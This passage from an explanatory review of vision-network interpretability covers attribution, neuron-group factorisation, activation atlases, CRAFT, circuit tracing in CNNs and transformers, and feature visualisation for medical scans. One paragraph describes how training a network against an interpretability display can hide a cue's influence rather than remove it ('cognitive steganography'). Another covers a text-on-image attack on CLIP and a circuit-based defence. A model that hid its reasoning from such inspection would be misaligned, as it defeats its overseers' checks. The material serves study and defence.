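| Total | 4 | −1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Attribution by position adds up each row. It shows that the first two positions mattered most, but not that the fur counted against the class. Attribution by channel adds up each column, which reveals the −1 for fur but does not show where the ears were. Keeping the nine entries separate preserves all of this information, but mixed4d would have 103,488 entries.

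The article's display shows attribution by position for all 1,000 classes at once, so a user can point at the kitten and see which classes that part of the image supports. To reduce the noise from max-pooling, the article's method divides the gradient within each neighbourhood in proportion to the activations. If a neighbourhood contains activations of 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the gradient.

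The same formula works between hidden layers if a later unit replaces the logit. It then estimates which earlier channels contributed to the floppy-ear channel's activation in this photograph, and which later channels the floppy-ear channel helped to activate. These estimates depend on the photograph, whereas an analysis of the weights describes connections that exist for every input.

### Neuron groups

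Many channels and positions are active together, so a display can treat them as one. To find such groups, the article flattens the cube of activations into a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ S C.

Each row of C describes a group as a mixture of channels, and the matching column of S gives the group's strength at each position. In the example, two groups reproduce A exactly. The ear-and-fur group has the channel mixture (4, 2, 0) and the strengths (1, 1, 0). The grass group has the mixture (0, 0, 3) and the strengths (0, 0, 1). Using a group's channel mixture as the direction to visualise produces a picture of that group.

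A group's attribution is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its gradient. The ear-and-fur group contributes 2 × (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25) = 3.0, and the grass group contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Together, the pictures, the maps of S and these two numbers summarise what the layer detected, where, and how much each group affected the logit.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in S or C, so groups can only add to one another. This makes the reconstruction less efficient, but the article reports that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful. For mixed4d, six groups need 4,344 numbers (196 × 6 for S and 6 × 528 for C) instead of 103,488.

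| Division of the layer | Attributions in the example | Pieces in mixed4d | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The nine entries | 103,488 | Nothing, but there are too many to read |
| Positions | 1.5, 1.5, 0.3 | 196 | Which channels were active |
| Channels | 4, −1, 0.3 | 528 | Where they were active |
| Groups | 3.0, 0.3 | 6, for example | Differences within a group, and any activation the groups fail to reproduce |

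The group's net effect of 3.0 hides the negative effect of the fur, because the factorisation used only the activations and put two channels with opposite effects into one group. Fitting the groups to the gradients instead would favour features that could change the output, while fitting them to the attributions would favour features that produced the current output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also tries to make the groups in one layer combine naturally into those in the next, by splitting each activation according to which later groups it contributes to, but says this may not be the best way to do it.

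Groups found for one photograph don't suit another. Suppose a second photograph shows a short-haired dog, with activations of (4, 0, 0) at the ear. The ear-and-fur group fits this best at a strength of 0.8, which gives (3.2, 1.6, 0). The display would then wrongly indicate shaggy fur, and the contribution to the logit would be 1.2 instead of 2.0. Ears and fur formed a group only because they occurred together in the first photograph.

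### Activation atlases

An overview of a whole dataset has to bring together activations from many images. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, do this by putting the activation grids of many photographs on a single map:

1. Collect: run a million training images through GoogLeNet and record the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
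2. Project: place these vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Average: lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Invert: generate an image for each average.
5. Label: average the attributions of the vectors in each cell, and name the cell after the class that it supports most.

The fourth step uses the objective (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ, which multiplies the usual h · v by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two images have activations h of (6, 8) and (5, 0). The first has the higher h · v, 6 against 5, although most of its activation is in the second channel. With n = 1 the scores are 3.6 and 5, so the image whose activations match v more closely scores higher.

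The atlas of mixed4c moves from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water are separate in this layer but appear together in the last layer, where the combination supports the class "sandbar". An atlas can also show only the cells that matter for one class. For "fireboat", mixed4d has clusters of windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat".

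In one such comparison, among the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", Carter and colleagues noticed a picture resembling the red stitching of a baseball, which the network apparently used to detect the shark's teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball could make the network classify a grey whale as a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images, and about two in five images switched to the intended class. With the best corner and size for each image, about half did. These results are much better evidence than the look of the map, because the prediction could have failed. However, they say that many comparisons suggest no such patch, and they tested only one network.

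The averages can mislead when a cell contains dissimilar vectors. If it held equal numbers of the example's two vectors, (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the average would be (2, 1, 1.5), and the atlas would show a mixture of ear, fur and grass that perhaps no photograph produces. Finer cells reduce this risk but make the map harder to read. The layout also depends on the projection's settings, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. An atlas can show only what its images contain, so it is worth making new ones for new material, as researchers have since done with tissue images. Carter and colleagues also tried replacing the projection and grid with k-means, a standard clustering method, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

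### CRAFT: groups that carry over

Unlike an atlas, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) treats an activation as a sum of parts. It factorises the activations of many images at once. The method collects the images that a network assigns to a class, including wrongly classified ones, cuts them into random crops and averages each crop's activations over its positions. Non-negative factorisation then gives a "concept bank" W, a set of channel mixtures that the images share. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and looks for the non-negative strengths of these mixtures that best reproduce the image's activations.

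In a large collection of images, some Labradors appear beside something shaggy and others don't, so factorising the images together can put ears and fur in separate groups.

To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the strength of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, run the rest of the network and record the output Y. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variance in Y that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed. For the two groups in the example, Y = 3.0m₁ + 0.3m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 9 to 0.09, so the indices are 0.99 and 0.01, and a tenfold difference in attribution becomes a hundredfold difference in the index. A group that lowered the logit by 3.0 would also score 0.99, because the index measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

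If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. It can also show where a concept appears in an image by tracing it back to pixels, and generate a picture of the concept with the same kind of objective as the atlases. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. These concept names are a human interpretation, but they suggest a more specific mistake than a heat map could.

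Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict a classifier's output on new images. A score of 1 means people did as well as those who had seen no explanations. For telling huskies from wolves, the concepts alone scored 1.38 and the concepts with maps of their locations scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best heat-map method. This supports combining "what" with "where". Adding the maps made little difference for fossil and modern leaves (1.12 without them and 1.15 with them). For two species of fox, both versions scored below 0.9, so people did worse than with no explanation.

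Factorising activations can also lose what the network needs. In the example, an error of 1 in the ear channel changes the logit by 0.5 and an error of 1 in the grass channel changes it by 0.1, but the factorisation treats the two errors as equally bad. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, started with images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct. They therefore add a second term to the loss:

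½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)),

where U contains the strengths, h computes the class probabilities from the activations, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This puts into practice the 2018 suggestion to choose what a factorisation prioritises.

With this term, the reconstructions kept every prediction correct in that test. Removing FACE's most important concepts also reduced accuracy faster than removing CRAFT's, with scores of 0.89 and 0.75 on ImageNet. Some advantage is expected, since FACE optimises for predictions, which these tests measure. The explanations can also change. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur of the body first. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand the new concepts as well as the old ones.

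The approach has spread beyond vision. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, group the neurons of language models according to their activations over many pieces of text. A neuron's weight in a group can be negative, but a group's strength in a given piece of text cannot. These groups were better than sparse autoencoders at steering the models' text towards a chosen concept, and about as good at detecting concepts.

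### Do units keep the same meaning?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises doubts about its own displays, including whether a neuron means roughly the same thing in every image and whether its picture captures that meaning. If not, a semantic dictionary could show a cat's face for a photograph of a car, as might happen with unit 55 in mixed4e.

The article's answer relies on earlier checks of GoogLeNet. Those checks used pictures generated without a learned image prior, so that the content came from the neuron. They also covered dataset examples over a range of activations and used the diversity term to search for other meanings. Many neurons passed, but some were polysemantic. For these, the article suggests showing several pictures or switching to better directions. It adds that a detector can be useful without being perfect, and that its mistakes can be informative. This answer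 is reasonable for GoogLeNet, but the article does not report how many neurons passed.

Later work has followed the suggestion about directions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, and people annotated 6,600 of the resulting features. Raters, including 16 non-experts, judged features and neurons without knowing which were which. They found the features easier to interpret in every layer, although features in the middle layers were often obscure.

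In a transformer, where a feature is active can be misleading even when the feature's meaning is clear. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe a sparse feature they call "despair". In one image its strongest activation was on an irrelevant patch of background, but attribution from the feature back to the pixels pointed to spilled pills. Restoring patches to a blank image in order of attribution generally recovered the feature's activation faster than restoring them in order of activation. An activation grid for a transformer therefore needs attribution just to show which part of the image each cell describes.

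### Can attribution be trusted?

The article also raises a doubt about attribution, because an output may depend on combinations of neurons. Suppose an output is the product of two activations, a × b, and both are 1. Activation times gradient gives each of them 1, so the attributions add up to 2 although the output is 1. Switching on a and then b would attribute the whole output to b, while the opposite order would attribute it all to a. The article calls this path-dependence.

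"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" answers that attribution between neighbouring layers is well founded because the connection between them is almost linear. Over longer distances, it reports that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to pixels, and it concludes that path-dependence was not the main concern. It reports this from experience and gives no measurements.

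Kim and colleagues have since compared attribution methods between the layers of a ResNet-50. Using 100 images, they removed an earlier layer's concepts in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly a later concept faded. Integrated gradients outperformed the other methods, including activation times gradient. It scales all the activations up from zero together and averages the gradient along the way. For a × b, this gives each activation ½, which adds up to the correct total.

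The result suggests that the simple 2018 formula was good enough for a demonstration but is no longer the best choice. However, the test used activations rebuilt from the concepts, with a relative error of 37% to 69% in the layers reported, so it is weaker evidence about the original activations. Kim and colleagues also use the method to draw graphs of concepts across layers. In the graph for a photograph of a tiger cat that the network labelled "boxer", one route led from the upper part of the image to boxer-like concepts, and another led from the lower half through striped-cat concepts to "tiger cat". They did not report testing whether covering the upper part changed the label.

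Noisy gradients are at least as much of a problem in transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses attribution to select the most important features in each layer, then measures how much of the class's logit they can reproduce on their own. For a standard vision transformer, the score was 74% with ordinary gradients and 94% with a correction for noise, compared with 30% for randomly chosen features. The links between layers were less complete, since removing the selected features in one layer reduced the selected features in later layers by only 54% on average. To keep the graphs readable, the method averages each feature over all the patches, so, like attribution by channel, it doesn't show where in the image a feature occurs.

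### Training a network against the display

The article also considers using such displays to train networks. People could give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions. This feedback might help with faults, such as bias, that are hard to notice in the outputs. Because nearly all the methods are differentiable, a program could also adjust the weights directly to improve what the display shows.

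*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that such training can reward a network for looking right in the display. Suppose people object whenever the grass group contributes to "Labrador retriever". Training might remove the network's reliance on grass, but it might instead move the information about grass into the ear channel, or spread it over many channels too weak to appear in any group. The display would look better in all three cases, but the network would still depend on grass in the last two. The article notes that related ideas have been called "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous. A display that people have used for training is therefore poor evidence that the training worked, and they would need a separate test, such as photographs of Labradors without grass.

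## Tracing how features are built from other features

Attribution can estimate how much GoogLeNet's floppy-ear channel contributed to the score of one photograph, but it doesn't explain how the network detects ears. That requires examining the weights that connect the channel to earlier channels. These weights are the same for every photograph. First-layer weights are easy to read because each one multiplies a red, green or blue pixel value, so a filter can be displayed as a small picture. In later layers, a weight between channel 237 and channel 447 can't be interpreted without knowing what the two channels detect. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares this to reading a computer program whose variables have no names, and uses feature visualisations as the names.

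### Three claims and what would refute them

*Zoom In* opened a series of Distill articles about this approach. In it, Olah and colleagues make three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them.
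- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is called universality.

They describe the claims as deliberately speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The first claim would fail if careful tests usually showed that apparent detectors respond to something else, for instance if "dog head" neurons responded to a kind of fur that mostly grows on heads. A few counterexamples wouldn't be enough, since Olah and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. The claim is also hard to disprove because any direction may count as a feature, so if a neuron makes no sense, a defender can reply that nobody has found the right direction yet.

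The second claim is easier to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, and that prediction can be wrong. Universality would fail if equally accurate networks had quite different features or built the same features in different ways. Circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to study a few important networks one at a time, and what they learned about one would not help with the next.

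### The car detector

GoogLeNet's layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars. The three neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights to it respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. A convolution has a separate weight for each position in its kernel, so the weights also show where each part raises the car neuron's activation. Windows raise it near the top, and wheels raise it near the bottom.

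The following weights are invented, and they reduce the window to two positions, but they show how such a circuit works.

| Earlier feature | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |
| Car body | 0.5 | 1 |

If each part has an activation of 1, an upright car with windows at the top and wheels and body at the bottom scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The same car upside down scores −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which the network sets to zero. A house with windows on two floors scores 2 − 1 = 1. A generated image for the channel might contain wheels and windows in a jumble, but the arrangement can be read from the weights. This prediction could be tested by turning photographs of cars upside down, but the published evidence for the car circuit is the match between the weights and the pictures, not an experiment of this kind.

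In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than building a better car detector. This is the superposition described earlier. It can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs, because the previous layer already had a neuron for cars alone. Olah and colleagues think that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. It also makes the circuit hard to trace just after the layer where it was easiest to follow.

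A circuit for dog heads has been tested more directly. Over several layers, GoogLeNet has separate neurons for heads facing left and right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. If this account is right, removing a neuron for right-facing heads should cause errors mainly for animals that face right. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks did cause the network to misclassify animals facing right.

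### Curve detectors and seven kinds of evidence

The best-studied circuit produces the ten curve detectors of layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together they span the full range of orientations, with some gaps.

Later curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in mixed3a. The weights from one early curve detector to one later detector form a 5 × 5 grid. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. Each positive weight is at a place where a short piece of the longer curve, with the right slope, should be. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next.

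GoogLeNet compresses the channels of mixed3a into a smaller number, sets negative values to zero, and then applies the 5 × 5 filters. To simplify reading these weights, Olah and colleagues multiply the compression and filter weights together and ignore the step that sets negative values to zero. Since mixed3a has 256 channels, each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 combined weights. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many of the smaller ones.

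*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) carried out several of the tests in detail, many of them on neuron 379.

| Evidence | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Generate images, with and without a diversity term | Always curves |
| Dataset examples | Label over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations | The strongest activations come from curves |
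| Synthetic curves | Draw curves of varying radius, orientation and colour | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above average; colour matters little |
| Tuning | Rotate photographs that activate one detector | Its activation fades as that of the next detector rises |
| Weights | Examine how earlier features feed into the detector | The pattern of short pieces, with no sign of a second cause |
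| Later use | Examine which later features take input from it | Circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved shapes |
| Hand-written replacement | Set the weights of a new network by hand | Similar responses to drawn curves |

The tests complement one another. Photographs that strongly activate neuron 379 often show clocks, so dataset examples alone might suggest that it detects clocks. Tests with drawn curves rule this out. The labelled images also cover weak activations, which visualisation misses because it shows only what activates the neuron most.

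The evidence is also least clear for weak activations. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the images by how strongly they activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. In many of the images without an obvious curve, a visualisation of the attribution revealed a faint one. Their explanation may well be right, but the visualisation shows an image in terms of the features of mixed3a, many of which are lines and curves, so it would tend to show something curved. The detectors are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations.

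In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how GoogLeNet builds curves by writing a replacement by hand. Their small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. These artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves approximately as GoogLeNet's own neurons did, over a range of radii and orientations. The test is demanding because a vague description of a circuit can't be turned into working weights. The result shows that the described procedure is enough to detect drawn curves. It doesn't rule out that GoogLeNet also does something else, and photographs would be a harder comparison because they contain clutter and texture.

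The researchers expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

### Do the same circuits form in other networks?

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, including networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They had also seen a less obvious feature, the high-low frequency detector, in several networks. These neurons, described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other is smooth. They seem to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Their recurrence is more interesting than that of curve detectors because nobody had set out to look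 for them.

Neurons in two networks can have highly correlated activations without detecting the same feature. A detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. Finding the same features connected in the same way in both networks would be better evidence.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* partly traces how a vision transformer builds curve features. In the second layer, its sparse features included curve detectors for different angles, which together covered the full circle. For one curve feature in a later layer, the most important inputs ran from colour contrast to lines, then to simple curves, and finally to the more complex curve. This sequence is much like the one in GoogLeNet, although the transformer has no built-in preference for nearby pixels beyond its patches. However, the paper inferred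 the connections from gradients, and they concern only low-level features. Unlike GoogLeNet, the transformer also divides images into patches, and one of its early features detects an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits the patch grid, not if it is split between several patches.

### Why transformers are harder to trace

In GoogLeNet, the weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is fixed, but a transformer's attention recalculates for each image how much every token takes from every other token, so there is no fixed weight between two positions. With 196 patches and a class token, there are 38,809 ordered pairs of tokens. Each layer also has several attention heads, which mix the tokens in parallel and in different ways.

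Residual connections add further routes between features. In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network) adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which all later parts take their input. A feature in layer 10 can therefore depend directly on something from layer 2. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 11,600 direct connections between its parts, if the parts are the input, heads, MLPs and logits. Each connection may carry thousands of features, which this count does not include.

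Polysemantic neurons add to the difficulty, as they do in GoogLeNet. Later researchers have mostly responded either by replacing neurons with sparse features or by using a program to search for the important connections instead of reading individual weights.

### Sparse features as parts of a circuit

Gorton's sparse autoencoders, which filled gaps among the curve detectors, covered GoogLeNet's first five layers. She trained each on 5 billion activations and made each dictionary two to eight times as large as the layer or branch it described. The autoencoders also split neurons that had blocked the analysis of circuits into separate features. One neuron in the second layer, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general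 boundary detector and one for fur.

Gorton also found that the version of GoogLeNet in the Lucent library differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which changed the network's behaviour considerably. Anyone comparing circuits across papers should therefore check that the papers studied the same version of the network. Her study provides better features for building circuits, but it doesn't trace the weights between them or measure what happens when one is removed.

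A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes later activations from them. A transcoder approximates this computation for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and is trained to reproduce its output using only a few active features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders on networks that process both images and text. Because the approximation is imperfect, the paper's circuits include an "error node" for the part of the output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

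*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing all 12 MLPs of a CLIP vision transformer with transcoders that imitate them lowered its accuracy on images of icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The model's top answer stayed the same for 90.2% of the images. The circuits averaged about 150 to 175 features per image, and the largest had 643. These circuits are far smaller than the network but still too large to examine the way Cammarata and colleagues examined curves. The transcoders also leave attention unchanged.

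*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) approximates each MLP's output as a sum of contributions from sparse features in the same layer and all earlier ones, which accounts for long routes through the residual stream. In two CLIP transformers, the sums typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, but the fit was worse in the middle layers. The method then scores how much each layer contributed to the final representation. Removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution clearly lowered accuracy, and keeping only the contributions of the top four of 12 layers was enough to recover accuracy. These results support the scores, although a score for a whole layer is much coarser than a circuit of features.

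### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces features without imitating the MLPs or attention at all. It takes the sparse features of each layer's residual stream and estimates how those in one layer affect those in the next. For an earlier feature u, a later feature d and a class score m, the importance of their connection is

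I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose that "round shape" has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of it adds 0.5 to "round fruit", and each unit of "round fruit" adds 0.4 to the score, the connection has an importance of 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6.

The search runs backwards through the network:

1. In the last layer, choose the k features that matter most for the class score.
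2. In the layer before, choose the k features whose connections to those already chosen have the highest total importance.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Choosing features by their connections to the circuit gave better results than choosing them by their total effect. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, with k = 3, the early layers contained features for green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. This progression is plausible, but most people would have guessed it beforehand, and the individual connections between features are estimates from gradients.

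The paper does test its circuits as a whole by intervening. It keeps the chosen features, sets the others to their medians, and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that all the features are at their medians. If the full model scores 10, the empty one 2 and the circuit 9.5, the faithfulness is 7.5/8, or 94%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images. The three networks are transformers that differ mainly in their training: ViT learned from labels, DINOv2 from images alone, and CLIP from images with captions.

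| Parts of the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sparse features | 94% | 85% | 82% |
| Chosen neurons | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| Random sparse features | 30% | 28% | 27% |

Sparse features clearly make better circuits than neurons here. Another test in the paper is less informative, because removing even random features from ViT destroyed 78% of the score, compared with 99.6% for the chosen features. The evidence for the connections is weaker than the evidence for the choice of features. In ViT, removing one layer's features from a random circuit reduced its later features by 36% on average, compared with the 54% mentioned earlier for the chosen features.

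The most convincing result is that circuits helped researchers find and remove features that were misleading a network. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one such photograph contained features for graffiti, containers and wheels. After the researchers removed the graffiti feature, and similar features for six other classes, the network became better at distinguishing images of the actual object from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that had analysed all the training images of each class scored 0.917. The researchers already knew that these seven classes had misleading cues, so the result doesn't show how often circuits would reveal unknown ones.

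### Searching by intervention

Gradients only predict the effect of removing a connection, but a program can also remove it and measure the effect. Rajaram and colleagues brought automated circuit search to vision models in 2024, and *EXP-CAM* (2025) credits them with showing that targeted edits to such circuits could alter predictions. For AlexNet, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* scores every connection by its contribution to a class and prunes the lowest-scoring ones. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the original performance on a test of how well a circuit can stand in for the class unit.

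Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test connections between the heads and MLPs of a transformer one by one. Their method, Vi-CD, works as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs of a class, such as zebras, that the network classifies correctly, and versions in which an image-editing model has replaced the zebra with background.
2. Run the network on both versions and store what each part adds to the residual stream.
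3. For one connection, replace the contribution from the original photograph with the one from the edited version.
4. If the class score hardly changes, leave the connection out of the circuit permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Continue with the next connection.

Suppose a part receives 3, 1 and 0.5 from three earlier parts for the original photograph, and 0.5, 1 and 0.4 for the edited one. Replacing the second or third original value with the edited one makes little or no difference, so the search drops both connections. Replacing the first lowers the total from 4.5 to 2, and if the class score also falls, the search keeps that connection.

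To save time, Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer a shared input, which reduces the 11,600 connections to about 2,000. In a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. Circuits from the best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy, which is a good reason to be careful with circuits that nobody has tested by intervention. Testing each connection separately is still slow, and Vi-CD has not yet been applied to the largest transformers.

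Because the background is the same in the original and edited photographs, connections that carry only information about the background make no difference and are left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the circuit then describes how the network recognises the object. But if the network recognises zebras partly by the savannah, the circuit will not show that.

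They also used circuits to defend CLIP against a simple attack, in which words written on an image make the network name the wrong class. They found the connections that carry the text's effect and subtracted the change that text typically causes in them. The success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Text around the border was harder to defend against, and the defence reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points in that case. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection, so the choice of connections seems to matter. This is stronger evidence than a circuit's accuracy because it tests a prediction about what happens when the network is changed.

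Vi-CD can find different circuits for the same class when it is given different photographs. Two such circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of all the connections that appeared in either. Żukowska and colleagues think that the network has several overlapping ways to do the same thing. The search may instead be picking up incidental details of the chosen photographs.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove such accidents. They delete each photograph from the set with a probability of 0.6, search for a circuit in what is left, and do this 1,000 times. A part belongs to the final circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of the searches, with an allowance for sampling error. In return, they can prove with 99.9% confidence that small changes to the set would not alter the decision about that part. The number of changes covered is

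r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where τ is the required share of votes, p is the deletion probability, and the brackets mean rounding down. At τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or swapping a single photograph. Other settings give larger guarantees, but they delete more photographs, which can harm the search when the set is small.

In their main experiments, Anani and colleagues selected channels of a ResNet-101 by attribution and tested the resulting circuit by setting all other channels to zero. The table shows accuracy for 100 classes on ImageNet and on two sets of harder photographs.

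| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept about a third of the channels, and the ordinary ones kept 70%. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes harmful parts and captures the concept better. But a circuit that classifies 94% of photographs correctly can't be a faithful account of a network that classifies 7% of the same photographs correctly. The test uses only photographs of each circuit's own class, so removing the channels that support other classes will raise accuracy even if, for example, a crocodile circuit would also classify a log as a crocodile. The accuracy figures for Vi-CD have the same weakness, though its intervention is gentler, replacing activations instead of deleting them.

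Generated images of the channels in the "digital watch" circuit illustrate the problem. The certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels removed by certification respond to hands and wrists. Removing them brings the circuit closer to what people mean by a watch, but makes it a less accurate description of ResNet-101 if the network uses wrists to recognise watches.

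## Generating images from medical classifiers

Most people can tell whether a generated image contains a wheel or a watch face, but if the network classifies chest X-rays, they may need a radiologist to judge whether a grey smudge looks like pneumonia. Medicine is still a good place to test feature visualisation, because doctors have written down many of the signs they look for, and researchers can compare the generated images with these signs.

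Fairly few studies have generated images from medical classifiers. *A scoping review of transfer learning research on medical image analysis* (Morid, Borjali and Del Fiol, 2020) examined 102 studies that adapted ImageNet networks to medical images, and only 33% of them included any visualisation. According to *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), most interpretability research on medical images used attribution because it is easy to apply. Its examples from mammograms and retinal scans are mainly heat maps and tests for named concepts rather than generated images.

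### What changes when the input is a scan

X-rays and MRI scans usually have one brightness value per pixel, while an ImageNet network expects three. Carloni (2025), in *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, therefore changed the first layer of VGG16 to accept a single channel. The search then starts from grey noise and omits the step that decorrelates red, green and blue. Skin photographs have three colour channels, but a colour matrix measured on ImageNet is unlikely to fit them. Mukaj (2024), in *Unveiling CNN Layer Contributions*, generated images from skin-lesion classifiers and got exaggerated reds and blues that the photographs did not contain. Mukaj suggests that the search amplifies contrast and that preprocessing and regularisation can also introduce colours.

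Brain scans are three-dimensional. The scans used in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter, 2022) measure 182 × 218 × 182, or about 7.2 million values, 48 times as many as a GoogLeNet input. The optimisation loop stays the same, but a smoothing penalty must compare neighbours along three axes, and people have to view the result slice by slice.

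Brightness scales also differ. Eitel and colleagues rescaled every scan to between 0 and 1, while Carloni adjusted X-rays to between 0 and 255, so a limit on pixel values that suits one network would be useless for the other. Eitel and colleagues also tried a filter that is supposed to preserve edges, but it smoothed the images too much, possibly because of the low values in the dark background around the brain.

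Smoothing is riskier for scans than for photographs because a diagnosis may depend on fine texture. If a disease appears as a fine mesh in the lung, a smoothing penalty may erase the mesh along with the noise. Researchers have mostly smoothed the images anyway, because leaving them unsmoothed also causes problems. In *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks*, Natekar and colleagues (2019) warn that activation maximisation often produces extreme pixel values or random repeating patterns.

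Random shifts and crops raise a different problem. Eitel and colleagues used scans that software had aligned to a standard brain, so each structure is in nearly the same place in every scan. A network trained on these scans could learn that a dark spot matters only in one location. An image that must still activate the network after large shifts can't show this dependence on location.

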